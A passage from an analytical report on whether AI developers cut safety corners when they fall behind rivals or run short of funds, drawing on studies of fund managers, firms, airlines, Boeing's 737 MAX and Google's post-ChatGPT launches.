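### Fund managers behind at mid-year

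Investment fund managers compete each year for rank, because investors put most of their new money into the top-ranked funds. *Compensation Structures in the Mutual Fund Industry*, by the finance researchers Keith Brown and Laura Starks in strategy+business, gives an example of a typical bonus scheme. A manager in the top quarter gets a bonus equal to a full year's salary, one in the next quarter gets half of that, and one in the bottom half gets nothing. A manager who is in the bottom half in June has little to lose from a gamble, since the bonus can't fall below zero.

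Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996), in *Of Tournaments and Temptations*, looked for such gambles in 334 growth funds between 1976 and 1991. They measured risk by volatility, the size of the swings in a fund's returns. Funds that were losing at mid-year increased their volatility more in the following months than funds that were winning. The effect grew over the period as the industry expanded and investors paid more attention to performance.

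Later researchers have disagreed about whether trailing fund managers take more risk. Busse (2001), in *Another Look at Mutual Fund Tournaments*, found no such pattern when he used daily returns instead of monthly ones. He traced the earlier result to biases in measuring volatility with monthly data. Schwarz (2012), in *Mutual Fund Tournaments*, pointed out that ranking funds by their mid-year returns also sorts them by how much risk they took in the first half. Because unusual levels of risk tend to drift back towards normal, managers can appear to respond to being ahead or behind even if none of them changes strategy. After correcting for this error, Schwarz found that trailing managers did raise their risk.

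*Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments* (Chen, Hughson and Stoughton, 2024) found nearly the reverse in daily data from 1999 to 2022, covering 58,419 yearly records of funds. It compared how funds changed their volatility between the first and second halves of the year. Funds in the bottom fifth at the end of June cut volatility by 0.34 percentage points more than funds in the middle, and those furthest behind cut it most. Funds in the top fifth cut it by 0.42 points more than the middle. These differences are small next to the average fund's volatility of 20%. Leaders still reduced risk slightly more than laggards did, which fits the 1996 comparison between the two groups, but in these data the laggards weren't taking extra risk to catch up.

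Chen and colleagues argue that the leader is the one who responds to the rankings. In a contest with at least three competitors, playing safe helps the leader only if the lead is big enough, because one of several rivals may get lucky. In their model, the lead needed to make playing safe worthwhile grows with the number of rivals. Consistent with this argument, each extra percentage point of lead in the data went with a further cut in volatility of about 0.6 points. Leaders with a narrow lead therefore took more risk than those with a wide lead, as expected under claim (b).

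Kempf, Ruenzi and Thiele (2008), in *Employment Risk, Compensation Incentives and Managerial Risk Taking*, suggest that trailing fund managers may become more careful because they want to keep their jobs as well as earn a bonus. In a rising market bonuses are large and dismissals are rare, while in a falling market fund companies close weak funds and lay off their managers. Using funds' shareholdings from 1980 to 2003, Kempf and colleagues found that trailing managers raised risk more than leading managers in rising markets and less in falling ones. Schwarz, however, found that trailing managers' behaviour did not depend on how the market had done in the first half of the year.

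*Leading-Effect, Risk-Taking, and Sabotage in Two-Stage Tournaments* examines two-stage team contests between professionals. Its data did not support the prediction that the losing side would take more risk in the final stage.

### From contests to companies

The weightlifting results are good evidence that position alone can change how much risk someone takes. They also suggest looking most closely at developers that are just short of a valuable prize, although it isn't obvious where the cutoff for a prize is in AI. A developer can make money without having the best model, and no final round fixes the ranking.

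If Kempf and colleagues are right, funding could change how a developer responds to falling behind. A trailing lab whose investors would leave after a scandal has a reason to be careful, like a manager in a falling market. A division with a forgiving parent company is more like a manager in a rising market, who can take more risks. This reverses the optimistic funding explanation, in which a patient parent makes careful work possible. But they also note that managers with extremely bad results may "gamble for resurrection" because they expect to lose their jobs anyway. A lab about to run out of money could be in the same position.

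It is less clear how much we can learn about corner-cutting from gambling in contests. A lifter who announces a heavier weight risks their own result and breaks no promise. Fund managers are a little closer to the AI case, since they gamble with other people's savings. But an AI developer that has fallen behind could bet everything on an untried training method and still run every safety test it had promised, or it could skip the tests and release a conventional model. Only the 2026 experiment gave people a choice between safe and unsafe development, and a setback there hurt only the player who had taken the risk.

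## How firms behave when they fall below their targets

A weightlifter decides alone how much to risk, while a company's decision passes through budgets, committees and yearly targets. Management researchers have studied how companies react to disappointing results since Richard Cyert and James March published *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* in 1963. Performance-feedback theory, which grew out of the book, allows for the influence of both a firm's standing among its rivals and its funding.

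### How managers judge a result

Cyert and March assumed that managers have too little time and information to find the best possible strategy. Instead they compare results with an aspiration level, the performance they regard as satisfactory. Audia and Greve (2006), in *Less Likely to Fail*, describe the reasoning, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Managers compare the firm's latest result with the aspiration level.
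2. They treat a result above it as a success and a result below it as a failure.
3. After a failure they search for a remedy, and after a success they mostly leave things alone.
4. They want to undo a failure more than they want to extend a success, so they accept more risk below the aspiration level than above it.

An aspiration level can come from the firm's own history or from its rivals. Researchers usually calculate the historical one as a weighted average:

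A(t) = a × A(t − 1) + (1 − a) × P(t − 1)

Here A is the aspiration level, P is performance, t is the year, and a is the weight on the old aspiration level. If a is low, managers quickly forget older results. Researchers try several values of a and keep the one that fits the data best. The social aspiration level is the average performance of the other firms in the same year.

To test the theory, researchers estimate separate slopes for results above and below the aspiration level:

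risk-taking = b₁ × (P − A, if above) + b₂ × (P − A, if below) + other factors

When a firm performs below its aspiration level, P − A is negative, so a negative b₂ means that the firm takes more risk the further it falls short.

Suppose an AI developer aspired to a benchmark score of 60 last year but scored only 50, and a, the weight on last year's aspiration, is 0.3. Its new historical aspiration level is 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 50 = 53. This year its model scores 55, while its rivals average 63. The developer is 2 points above its historical aspiration level and 8 points below its social one. With invented slopes of b₁ = −0.5 and b₂ = −2, the comparison with its own past lowers its risk-taking by 1 unit, and the comparison with its rivals raises it by 16.

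A developer can improve and still fall behind its rivals, which must be common when every company's models are getting better. Managers who compare results only with their own company's past soon get used to mediocre results, but managers who watch their rivals don't as long as those rivals keep improving.

Race position is a social comparison, so it can explain corner-cutting only if managers care about rivals. Audia and Greve cite earlier work by Greve, who found strong effects of social aspiration levels (targets based on other firms' performance) among radio stations and suggested that managers look to rivals when they think their firms are alike. AI developers run the same benchmarks and sell similar products, so their managers probably look to rivals too. Which rivals they choose also matters, because a laboratory that measures itself against the leader will fall short much more often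 than one that measures itself against the average. *Self-Assessment versus Self-Improvement Motives*, a meta-analysis of 99 studies, proposes that a firm's reasons for choosing its comparison group also affect how it responds.

### The fear of going under

Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton proposed in 1981 that very poor results make managers cautious, a response they called threat rigidity. In their account, managers see such results as a danger to the firm instead of a gap they can close. They become anxious, take in less information and consider fewer options, so they stick to what they know. Cyert and March's theory predicts risk-taking in the same situation.

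The evidence was mixed. Audia and Greve reviewed it and found only six studies in which performance below the aspiration level had affected firms' risk-taking. Four found that firms took more risk, and two found that they took less.

In *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking* (1987), James March and Zur Shapira compared executives' ideas about risk with those of decision theorists. Their 1992 model offers a way to reconcile the two theories. In this model, managers have two reference points, the aspiration level and a survival point, where performance is so low that the firm fails. Managers who focus on the aspiration level take more risk as results get worse, while those who focus on the survival point take less, because each bad result brings the firm closer to failure. *Aspirations or survival*, which reports four randomised studies of individual choices, offers some support.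 Participants who focused on an aspiration level were more likely to choose a risky option when they were below it than above it.

Audia and Greve add that managers focus on whichever is nearer, the firm's target or its survival point. Slack lowers the survival point, because a firm with plenty of money and staff can survive many bad years.

Both explanations of corner-cutting matter here, because race position determines how far a developer is from its aspiration level and funding determines how far it is from its survival point. Managers should switch from taking risks to avoiding them when performance falls below the midpoint between the aspiration level (A) and the survival point (S), which is (A + S)/2.

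The table continues the invented example. The survival point is the score at which backers would give up.

| Developer | Score | Aspiration level | Survival point | Switch to caution below | Predicted response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich laggard | 55 | 63 | 20 | 41.5 | Takes more risk |
| Poor laggard | 55 | 63 | 50 | 56.5 | Becomes cautious |
| Comfortable leader | 75 | 60 | 20 | 40 | Little reason to take risks |

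The two laggards have the same race position but behave differently because of their funding, which is a problem for the explanation based on position alone. The difference is at least as big a problem for the optimistic funding explanation, because a patient parent company makes the laggard bolder. The rich laggard should take more risk as it drops from 63 towards 41.5, and only then become careful.

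Predictions for the leader are vaguer. If its lead shrinks, it is not as far above its aspiration level and should take slightly more risk, which is a mild version of claim (b). If its managers regard anything short of first place as failure, losing the lead would change their behaviour much more abruptly. A leader with a lot of slack might also take some risks because it could absorb the losses.

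### Large and small shipbuilders

Audia and Greve tested these ideas on 178 yearly records from 11 Japanese shipbuilders between 1974 and 1995. They measured resources by the number of employees and risk by the expansion of factories. Expansion is risky because demand for ships often collapses, which makes equipment such as a new shipyard crane hard to sell.

Small firms became more cautious when they fell below their historical aspiration levels (targets based on their own past performance), while large firms became bolder. For machinery, the slope below the aspiration level was 0.744 for the smallest firm, with 538 employees, and −2.670 for the largest, with 78,104. These slopes imply that if return on equity (profit as a share of the owners' investment) fell another 10 percentage points below the aspiration level, the smallest firm would have about 7% less machinery and the largest about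 31% more. The contrast was less clear on other measures. When Audia and Greve examined overall factory expansion using return on assets, the largest firms showed no significant response to a shortfall.

The difference between small and large firms remained after Audia and Greve controlled for operating cash flow, so it is less likely that small shipbuilders held back from expanding merely because they had no cash that year. Expansion also increased the debts of small firms significantly but not those of large ones, so small firms had good reason to be nervous about it.

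This study comes closest to testing how rich and poor laggards differ, and its results mostly match the two-point model's predictions. But it covers only 11 firms, and large and small firms differ in much more than their finances. Falling below rivals' average performance also had no significant effect on expansion, which fits poorly with the position explanation. Only the comparison with a firm's own past mattered. Audia and Greve think this may be because shipyards differ so much that their managers did not see rivals as a useful standard.

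Across many industries, firms respond to poor results, but on average only slightly. *Unfinished business* (2023), a meta-analysis of 205 studies with about 3.4 million yearly records of firms, found a correlation of −0.076 between performance below target and firms' responses, such as risk-taking, research spending and changes of strategy. Firms responded more as they fell further short, but this accounts for only about 0.6% of the variation in what they did. The small average could come from large effects in opposite directions, as in shipbuilding, or it could mean that poor results have little effect on what firms do.

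The meta-analysis found no significant overall relationship for firms above their aspiration level. This result provides little support for claim (b), although a leader whose lead is shrinking is only one of many kinds of firm in that range.

The correlation below the aspiration level was also weaker in studies that took chief executives' time in the job or career experience into account, at −0.059 compared with −0.110 in the other studies. *Unfinished business* attributes this to overconfidence, since a long-serving chief executive can remember many past successes and may see less need to react. A lagging developer still run by its founder might therefore respond less to bad news than its race position would suggest.

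### When firms break rules

Misstating a company's profits is closer to corner-cutting, as this report defines it, than building a factory is, because it breaks a promise. *Financial Misrepresentation, Executive Compensation, and Firm Performance* (Harris and Bromiley, 2005) studied 435 American firms that had to correct their accounts because of errors or fraud. It matched each one with a firm in the same industry that had similar sales and had made no such correction.

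Firms that did badly compared with their industry were more likely to misstate their results. Harris and Bromiley estimate that the odds of misstatement rise by a factor of about 1.7 for every 10 percentage points a firm's return on assets falls below the industry average. For a firm 50 points below, the predicted chance of misstatement over five years was more than 40%. How far a firm had fallen below its own past performance made no significant difference. According to the University of Virginia, *Incentives to Cheat*, the version published two years later, found the same industry effect.

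This is the best support for claim (a) among the studies of firms, because it concerns rule-breaking and the comparison that matters is with rivals. However, a false profit figure closes the reported gap by itself, so the offence resembles inflating a benchmark score more than skipping a safety test. Regulators and auditors may also examine struggling firms more closely, and nobody can count misstatements that went undiscovered.

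Harris and Bromiley also cite older research on other offences. It found that firms in poorly performing industries committed crimes more often, and that firms with poor past results were more likely to commit environmental crimes. Environmental crimes are a closer match for unsafe AI development because the harm falls largely on outsiders.

Yet success can also lead to rule-breaking. Harris and Bromiley were surprised to find that firms performing far better than they had in the past were more likely to misstate their results. If a firm's return on assets had risen by 40 percentage points in a year, its predicted chance of misstatement over five years was more than 35%. They suspect that after an exceptional year, perhaps a lucky one, investors expect another, and some managers who can't repeat their results falsify them.

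*Why "good" firms do bad things* (Mishina, Dykes and colleagues, 2010) found a similar pattern in a wider range of offences. Among large American manufacturers in the S&P 500, results above a firm's own aspiration level and results above outsiders' expectations each made illegal activity more likely. The researchers attribute this to hubris and to fear of losing what the firm has gained. The effect of beating outsiders' expectations was stronger for prominent firms.

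Pacific Standard's *Moral Dilemma of ‘What Have You Done For Me Lately?’* reports that prominent firms, meaning those on *Fortune* magazine's yearly list of most admired companies, were responsible for 382 of the 469 incidents in the data. This is weak evidence that prominence makes incidents more likely, because the researchers found incidents partly by searching newspapers, which write more about famous companies. The count also does not show how many of the firms were prominent.

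Still, these two studies make it hard to believe that only laggards break rules. An AI company that has just released the world's best model, and whose valuation assumes it will do so again, looks much like a firm after an exceptional year. Such a company faces pressure partly from investors, which favours the funding explanation, and partly from the fear of being overtaken, which is claim (b). The studies can't separate the two, because a manufacturer's profits don't measure its race position or its source of funding.

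### Accidents in airlines and railways

Peter Madsen, a professor at Brigham Young University, compared accident records with profits at 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007. According to the university, an airline was most likely to have an accident when its profits were very close to its target. The likelihood fell by 7% for every 10% that profits deviated from the target in either direction.

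Most of the 915 accidents presumably happened without anyone deciding to be unsafe, and some were as minor as a baggage cart hitting a plane. Madsen thinks people trying to reach a goal take risks without noticing. He does not think managers consciously cut safety spending to hit a target. He found the same pattern in 5,829 less serious incidents.

If the pattern holds for AI, developers should be most dangerous when they are just short of a target or have just passed it. The weightlifters just outside the medals behaved similarly. But Madsen's targets came from each airline's own recent results, so his study does not show what happens when an airline falls behind a competitor.

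Vibha Gaba and Henrich Greve studied airlines worldwide and found that fear for survival can make a firm pay more attention to safety. They looked at how airlines changed their fleets after crashes that destroyed an aircraft. INSEAD, the business school, reports that less profitable airlines responded more strongly to safety goals because managers connected safety with the firm's survival. However, INSEAD Knowledge's *How airlines manage conflicts between profits and safety* warns passengers against switching to struggling airlines, since there is good evidence that safety records decline when margins are low.

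Companies can also have aspiration levels for safety itself. Dahlin and Baum (2007), in *Aspiration performance and railroads' patterns of learning from train wrecks and crashes*, studied large American freight railways from 1975 to 2001. When a railway's accident rate moved away from its aspiration level, it learned less from its own accidents and more from those of other railways. The study measures learning rather than risk-taking, so it does not test either explanation of corner-cutting. But it suggests that when managers have a safety target and miss it, their search for a remedy can improve safety. AI developers have public capability rankings that change with every release, but no safety measure as regular or as simple as an accident rate.

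### What an AI developer's managers fear most

Researchers do not seem to have tested performance-feedback theory on AI developers yet. The theory is hard to apply to them mainly because "risk" can mean either financial risk or safety risk. For a shipbuilder, risk meant spending money on a factory, so a threatened firm could reduce risk by spending less. An AI developer that cuts safety testing saves money and time but increases the risk of releasing an unsafe model. A developer that is behind and short of money might cancel an ambitious training run and shorten its safety tests in the same month. Threat rigidity would explain the cancelled run, but it would not make the shorter tests any less likely.

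How careful a struggling firm is therefore depends largely on what its managers believe would destroy it. An airline that may not survive another crash has reason to be careful. A start-up living on its investors' money may fear falling behind its rivals more than an accident, since the investors could leave, and the wish to survive would then make it less careful. Falling behind in the race moves an AI laboratory funded this way further below its aspiration level and closer to its survival point at the same time, so the caution predicted for a laggard with little money may never appear.

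*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), which examines liability and insurance for advanced AI, describes another reason to worry about poorly funded laboratories. A company is "judgment-proof" if it owns too little to compensate the victims of an accident in full. Because it can lose only what it owns, it has too little reason to prevent very large accidents. Studies of environmental damage have found strong evidence of this effect. A conglomerate division has more to lose because its parent's other businesses are at stake, although the damage from a big enough catastrophe would exceed even a rich parent's assets. On this argument, funding directly affects a developer's incentive to prevent accidents, whatever its position in the race.

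Both theories of poor performance assume that managers notice a bad result and react to it. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes a more gradual process, in which a team departs from a safety norm, nothing goes wrong, and after enough repetitions the departure becomes normal. The paper traces this process through the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, and argues that AI developers are now going through it. Commercial pressure starts the process by making those who want to delay a release prove that it is unsafe. Each release without a disaster then makes the next one easier to approve.

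Barkett and colleagues argue from cases they chose, all of which ended in disaster, and have no data on developers' race positions or funding. They acknowledge that such cases show how the drift works but not how often it ends in failure. If they are right about AI, though, a successful developer is as exposed to the drift as a struggling one, and perhaps more so, because it can point to more uneventful releases.

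Their argument also makes it harder to infer from timing why a developer cut corners. A developer that shortened its safety tests to catch up may keep them short after the pressure lifts, because by then its staff regard the shorter tests as normal.

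## Boeing's 737 MAX: a catch-up decision and its safety cost

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing had developed the aircraft in a hurry after its European rival, Airbus, launched a more efficient one. Boeing was publicly traded both before and after it fell behind, so the case shows what one company did when its position changed while its type of funding stayed the same.

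Much of the evidence comes from the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation. Republicans on the committee called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The committee report's judgments may be harsh, but it quotes Boeing's emails, minutes and presentations at length.

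### From a new aircraft to new engines

In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its existing A320 with new engines that promised up to 15% better fuel efficiency. The next month James Albaugh, who ran Boeing's airliner business, told employees he did not expect to put new engines on Boeing's competing aircraft, the 737 NG. He preferred to build a new small aircraft, which might be ready towards the end of the decade.

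American Airlines had bought only from Boeing for more than ten years. In spring 2011 its chief executive reportedly phoned Boeing's chief executive and warned him that American was about to order hundreds of aircraft from Airbus. Boeing dropped the new design. In July American ordered 260 aircraft from Airbus, including 130 A320neos, but also promised to buy 100 re-engined 737s.

Boeing announced the 737 MAX that August, seven months after Albaugh's talk, with commitments from five airlines for 496 aircraft. Boeing chose to put new engines on the 737 partly to save money. An industry analyst estimated that this would cost about $3 billion, compared with about $10 billion for a new aircraft. According to the House Transportation Committee, Boeing also believed it had no time to design one from scratch.

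### Why the new engines needed new software

The engines on the 737 NG cleared the ground by only 17 inches, so larger ones would not fit in the same place. Boeing mounted the larger engines further forward and higher, which made the nose more likely to rise in some conditions. If the nose was already high and the pilots added thrust, it rose further. An aircraft that meets the oncoming air at too steep an angle can stall, meaning its wings lose lift and it starts to fall. In one test manoeuvre the pilots also felt the control column slacken, although the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, requires a smooth response.

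Boeing first considered adding small metal vanes to the wings, but they did not solve the problem. It then added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). Sensors on the fuselage measured the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. When the angle was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, an adjustable surface on the tail, to push the nose down without a command from the pilots. But if a faulty sensor gave a high reading during normal flight, MCAS would push the nose towards the ground.

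As first designed, MCAS worked only at high speed, in conditions that airline pilots rarely meet, and moved the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the aircraft also handled badly near a stall at lower speeds, Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if a part failed.

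Each 737 MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. Boeing had not classed MCAS as critical to safety and expected pilots to correct any malfunction, so it accepted the risk that one sensor might fail. Boeing had been more careful with an earlier version of MCAS, on a refuelling tanker for the US Air Force.

| | Air Force tanker | 737 MAX before the crashes |
|---|---|---|
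| Angle-of-attack sensors in use | At least two | One at a time |
| Nose-down movements | One per activation | Repeated |
| Power to push the nose down | Limited | Enough to force the aircraft into a dive |
| How pilots could stop it | Pull back on the stick | Follow a procedure for a runaway stabiliser |

A military tanker is an imperfect standard for an airliner, but Boeing clearly knew how to build a safer version of MCAS. The 737 MAX version also violated Boeing's own design requirement that MCAS "not interfere with dive recovery". Boeing therefore did less than its own rules and earlier practice required, which is most of what this report means by corner-cutting.

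It is harder to show that anyone knowingly chose the danger. The chief project engineer told the committee's staff that when he approved the 2016 redesign, he did not know that MCAS relied on one sensor or that it could activate repeatedly. That June, a Boeing reviewer asked what would happen if the sensor data were faulty, and a colleague incorrectly replied that MCAS would shut down immediately.

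### How sales promises became engineering limits

Boeing wanted airlines to be able to move their pilots from the 737 NG to the 737 MAX without training them in a flight simulator. The FAA has five levels of training, from A (the lightest) to E, for pilots who switch between versions of an aircraft. Boeing aimed for level B, which pilots can complete on a computer.

In December 2011 Boeing promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million on each 737 MAX if the FAA required simulator training. By early 2017 Southwest had ordered 200 and held options on another 191, so the promise could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million. Moody's, a credit-rating agency, estimated that Boeing made $12 million to $15 million on each aircraft. Boeing could have afforded the discount, which would have taken about 7 or 8% of its profit on a typical sale.

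Boeing may have worried more about losing other customers. In 2015 its chief technical pilot for the 737 warned managers that a simulator requirement would be "unrecoverable" for some airlines, because they lacked simulators. Boeing had already announced in 2014, two years before the FAA decided, that pilots would not need simulator training.

The training goal kept at least one safety feature off the aircraft. In 2013 an engineer asked for a synthetic airspeed indicator, which calculates the aircraft's speed so that pilots can check the measured speed against it. Boeing had installed one on its 787. Managers refused because of the cost and because the feature might have led the FAA to require simulator training. This is the clearest example in the committee's evidence of a sales target overriding a safety proposal.

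The same goal shaped what Boeing told outsiders about MCAS. In May 2013 the chief project engineer listed MCAS among the risks to level B training. Within weeks, employees agreed to describe it outside the company as an addition to the existing speed trim system, because calling it a new function might bring "greater certification and training impact". A Boeing employee whose job was to represent the FAA's interests approved the plan.

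Three years later, on the morning that managers approved the more powerful MCAS, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the committee could not establish whether the technical pilot did. Boeing's chief executive later said that the company had wanted to avoid giving pilots more information than was useful. That aim is reasonable for a manual, but it does not explain why the 2013 minutes discuss cost and certification.

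Boeing also had reason to want more training for pilots. In a simulator test in November 2012, one of its own pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and he found the result "catastrophic". The FAA assumes in its guidance that pilots will respond within four seconds. Boeing recorded the slow response in at least six versions of an internal document, but the committee found no evidence that it told the FAA or the airlines, which the law did not require it to do.

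In 2012, to save money, Boeing cut 2,000 hours from its plan for retesting the aircraft's electronics after changes, and it considered cutting 8,000 hours of work on an engineering simulator. The testing cut is more telling than the countdown clock that managers kept in a conference room to remind staff of the schedule. Many ordinary projects have a clock like that, so it is weak evidence of dangerous haste.

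In August 2016, the FAA provisionally approved level B training for the aircraft, which it estimated pilots could complete in about two hours. It certified the aircraft in March 2017.

### Two crashes and what investigators found

On October 28, 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit told the crew to cut the power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. The next day, a different crew flew the same aircraft without knowing this. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. On March 10, 2019, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS four times on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed after six minutes, killing 157 people.

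The FAA could have grounded the 737 MAX between the two crashes. In December 2018 it estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, killing more than 2,900 people. It let airlines keep flying the plane while Boeing worked on the software. In January 2019 Boeing still argued that MCAS did not affect flight safety and asked for level A training, which would have required pilots only to read about the system.

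The House Transportation Committee blamed Boeing's faulty technical assumptions, its managers' lack of openness and the FAA's "grossly insufficient" oversight. It also listed pressure to compete with Airbus among the main causes. People inside Boeing had raised concerns about the single sensor and repeated activation before certification, but the company dismissed those concerns or failed to address them properly.

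A year earlier, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel with members from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, had published *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), which concentrated on certification. The panel found that Boeing had not updated some certification documents after it expanded MCAS, and that FAA staff had received information about the system in fragments. The panel thought that if the staff had fully understood MCAS, they would probably have ordered a special review and discovered that the stabiliser could overpower the pilots' controls.

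Boeing disputes part of this account. It told the committee that its employees had repeatedly disclosed MCAS to the FAA by name and described it as new. The committee accepted that Boeing had not hidden the system altogether, but concluded that Boeing had played down its importance.

### The legal outcome

Boeing will probably never face a criminal trial over the crashes. Wicho (2025) reports in *Boeing se libra, probablemente para siempre, del juicio* that a US judge dismissed the case at the Justice Department's request, despite disagreeing with the decision.

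Civil cases against Boeing have continued. A federal jury in Illinois awarded $29 million to the family of a United Nations engineer who died in the Ethiopian crash, according to Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*. Law360's *Norwegian Air Affiliates Seek Boeing Exec Depo In 737 Case* describes a suit in which subsidiaries of the airline Norwegian Air accuse Boeing of overstating the aircraft's safety. Investors have also accused Boeing of concealing safety problems, but an appeals court reversed a ruling that had let them sue as a group, according to Law360's *4th Circ. Overturns Class Cert. In Boeing Investor Case*.

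By January 2020, Boeing put the cost of the crashes at nearly $19 billion. Fitting new engines to the 737 had been expected to save it about $7 billion compared with building a new aircraft.

### Race position, shareholders or the regulator

The records from 2011 are good evidence for the position explanation. Boeing had the same type of owner and the same head of its airliner business in August as in January, but a major customer was now about to leave for a rival with a better product. Boeing was behind in one product but strong overall, and theories of aspiration levels predict that a firm in that situation will take more risk.

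But Boeing could have fitted new engines to an old aircraft without cutting corners on safety, so an explanation based on race position also has to account for the later lapses. The schedule and the training goal plausibly link Boeing's position to those lapses. Airlines that already flew the 737 had a reason to stay with Boeing if their pilots could switch to the new model cheaply, and requiring simulator training would have weakened that advantage over Airbus.

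Being behind Airbus explains Boeing's conduct after 2011 less well. When the FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017, Boeing had more than 3,600 orders from 83 customers. Those orders don't prove that Boeing had caught up, but they should have eased its fear of losing the market. That summer its chief technical pilot was still talking an airline out of simulator training. In August Boeing discovered that a light meant to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed did not work on most of the aircraft. It planned to wait until 2020 to fix the fault and did not tell airlines until after the first crash. Perhaps the promises it had made while behind still bound it, or perhaps its staff had come to see such risks as normal.

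The 787, which Boeing had designed from scratch, had similar failures. After battery fires grounded that aircraft in 2013, US accident investigators found flawed safety assumptions and inadequate FAA oversight. The A320neo can't have caused those failures, so some of what went wrong with the 737 MAX probably had older or broader causes.

Many critics blame pressure for shareholder returns, which they trace to Boeing's 1997 merger with McDonnell Douglas. McDonnell Douglas's former chief executive later said he had wanted Boeing "run like a business rather than a great engineering firm". The economist William Lazonick calculated that Boeing spent $43.1 billion on share buybacks and $17.4 billion on dividends between 2013 and 2019. The total is about six times the estimated cost of developing a new aircraft. He suggests these payments may have left too little for testing and safety analysis.

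The spending shows that Boeing could have afforded more safety work, but it does not explain why Boeing changed its plans in 2011. The payments in Lazonick's total came later, and the merger was already 14 years old. In January 2011, under the same shareholders, Albaugh still preferred the more expensive aircraft. More money also would not have made a new aircraft ready much sooner.

Shareholder pressure better explains the later cost-cutting, such as the cuts to testing. It also fits an exchange in July 2018, when Ed Pierson, a supervisor at the 737 factory, urged the programme's general manager to halt production over safety concerns. Pierson testified that he said the military would stop in that situation, and that the manager replied, "The military is not a profit-making organization." By then Boeing was hurrying to deliver aircraft it had already sold.

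The regulatory explanation starts with Boeing's employees doing much of the FAA's work. The FAA lets manufacturers' staff check designs on its behalf, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing. In a company survey that year, 39% of respondents who did this work said they perceived "undue pressure". According to Insurance Journal (2019), the international panel also found evidence of such pressure and "an inadequate number of FAA specialists".

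Delegation helps explain why nobody stopped Boeing, but not why Boeing wanted to avoid scrutiny. The June 2013 minutes, which record concern about costs and training, are more direct evidence of its motive. Weak oversight probably made both competitive and financial pressure more dangerous. After the first crash, an internal FAA review found that Boeing had broken no certification rules, which suggests that the rules were inadequate.

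The case is strong evidence that falling behind can make a company reverse a major decision and work to a tight schedule. It is weaker evidence that falling behind caused the safety failures, because Boeing had similar problems on another aircraft and also faced financial pressure.

### How aviation differs from AI

Boeing could not deliver the 737 MAX until the FAA had certified it. AI developers mostly judge their own models, so a developer in a hurry has less reason to hide a shortcut from a regulator. Outsiders may therefore find its shortcuts easier to detect than Boeing's, though they may also have more trouble stopping them.

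Aviation engineers also know much better than AI developers what counts as failure. Boeing could time a pilot's response in a simulator and compare it with the four seconds in the FAA's guidance. AI developers have no equally settled standard for how much help a model may give someone who wants to build a weapon.

When an airliner crashes, investigators can count the dead and often trace the cause to a particular part. Harm from an AI model may be spread across many users or never be discovered, and a developer that skips a test may face no consequences for years. Visible signs of corner-cutting therefore show that a developer took a risk, but not how much harm resulted.

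The 737 MAX took more than five years to go from launch to certification. An AI developer could fall behind and catch up several times in that period, which gives researchers more changes of position to study.

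## Google: one owner, changing positions

Google has fallen behind its rivals and caught up twice since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Alphabet has owned it and paid for its models the whole time. If a developer's conduct depends on its owner, Google should have been about equally careful throughout. Under claim (a), it should have been least careful in 2023 and mid-2026, when it was behind. Under claim (b), its least careful periods should also include 2025, when it had a narrow lead to protect.

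### Behind after ChatGPT

Google had a chatbot before ChatGPT came out. A January 2023 New York Times report, reprinted in the Deccan Herald, describes LaMDA, a Google system that could rival ChatGPT but that the company had offered to only a small number of people. Even Google's engineers struggled to access its most advanced models. A former employee told Bloomberg, in the investigation reprinted in Insurance Journal, that engineers often tried ideas on other companies' models and then looked for a way through Google's bureaucracy.

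In late 2022 Google was clearly behind in AI products, and its managers acted as if they were losing. It may not have been a laggard in the strict sense, because race position is about capability. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, declared a "code red". The founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who had given up their daily roles in 2019, came back to review the company's AI strategy. Google planned to unveil more than 20 new products in 2023. Its managers had reason to worry about its $149 billion search business, because people might start asking a chatbot instead of a search engine.

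The New York Times also reviewed a slide presentation of Google's plans. Google's priorities for a version of its search engine with chatbot features were to get facts right, ensure safety and get rid of misinformation. It set a lower bar for other products, promising only to try to curb hateful, dangerous or false output. According to the newspaper, Google had set up a fast-track review called the "Green Lane" to push the employees who check products for fairness and ethics to approve them sooner. The company would "recalibrate" how much risk it was willing to take. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded on Twitter that "recalibrate" obviously meant "increase", and promised that OpenAI would accept less risk as its models became more powerful.

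Within two months of ChatGPT's release, Google wrote its decision to accept more risk into its plans. Outsiders usually have to infer that a developer has made such a decision from a document published late or a short testing period.

### The launch of Bard

In December 2022 Jen Gennai, who led AI governance at Google, called a meeting of the group that upholds the company's AI principles. She suggested that some compromises might be necessary to speed up releases. Google scores its products in several categories for their readiness for the public. Child safety still had to reach 100%, but Gennai said that fairness, Google's term for reducing bias, might not need to reach 99% and might be at "80, 85 percent, or something".

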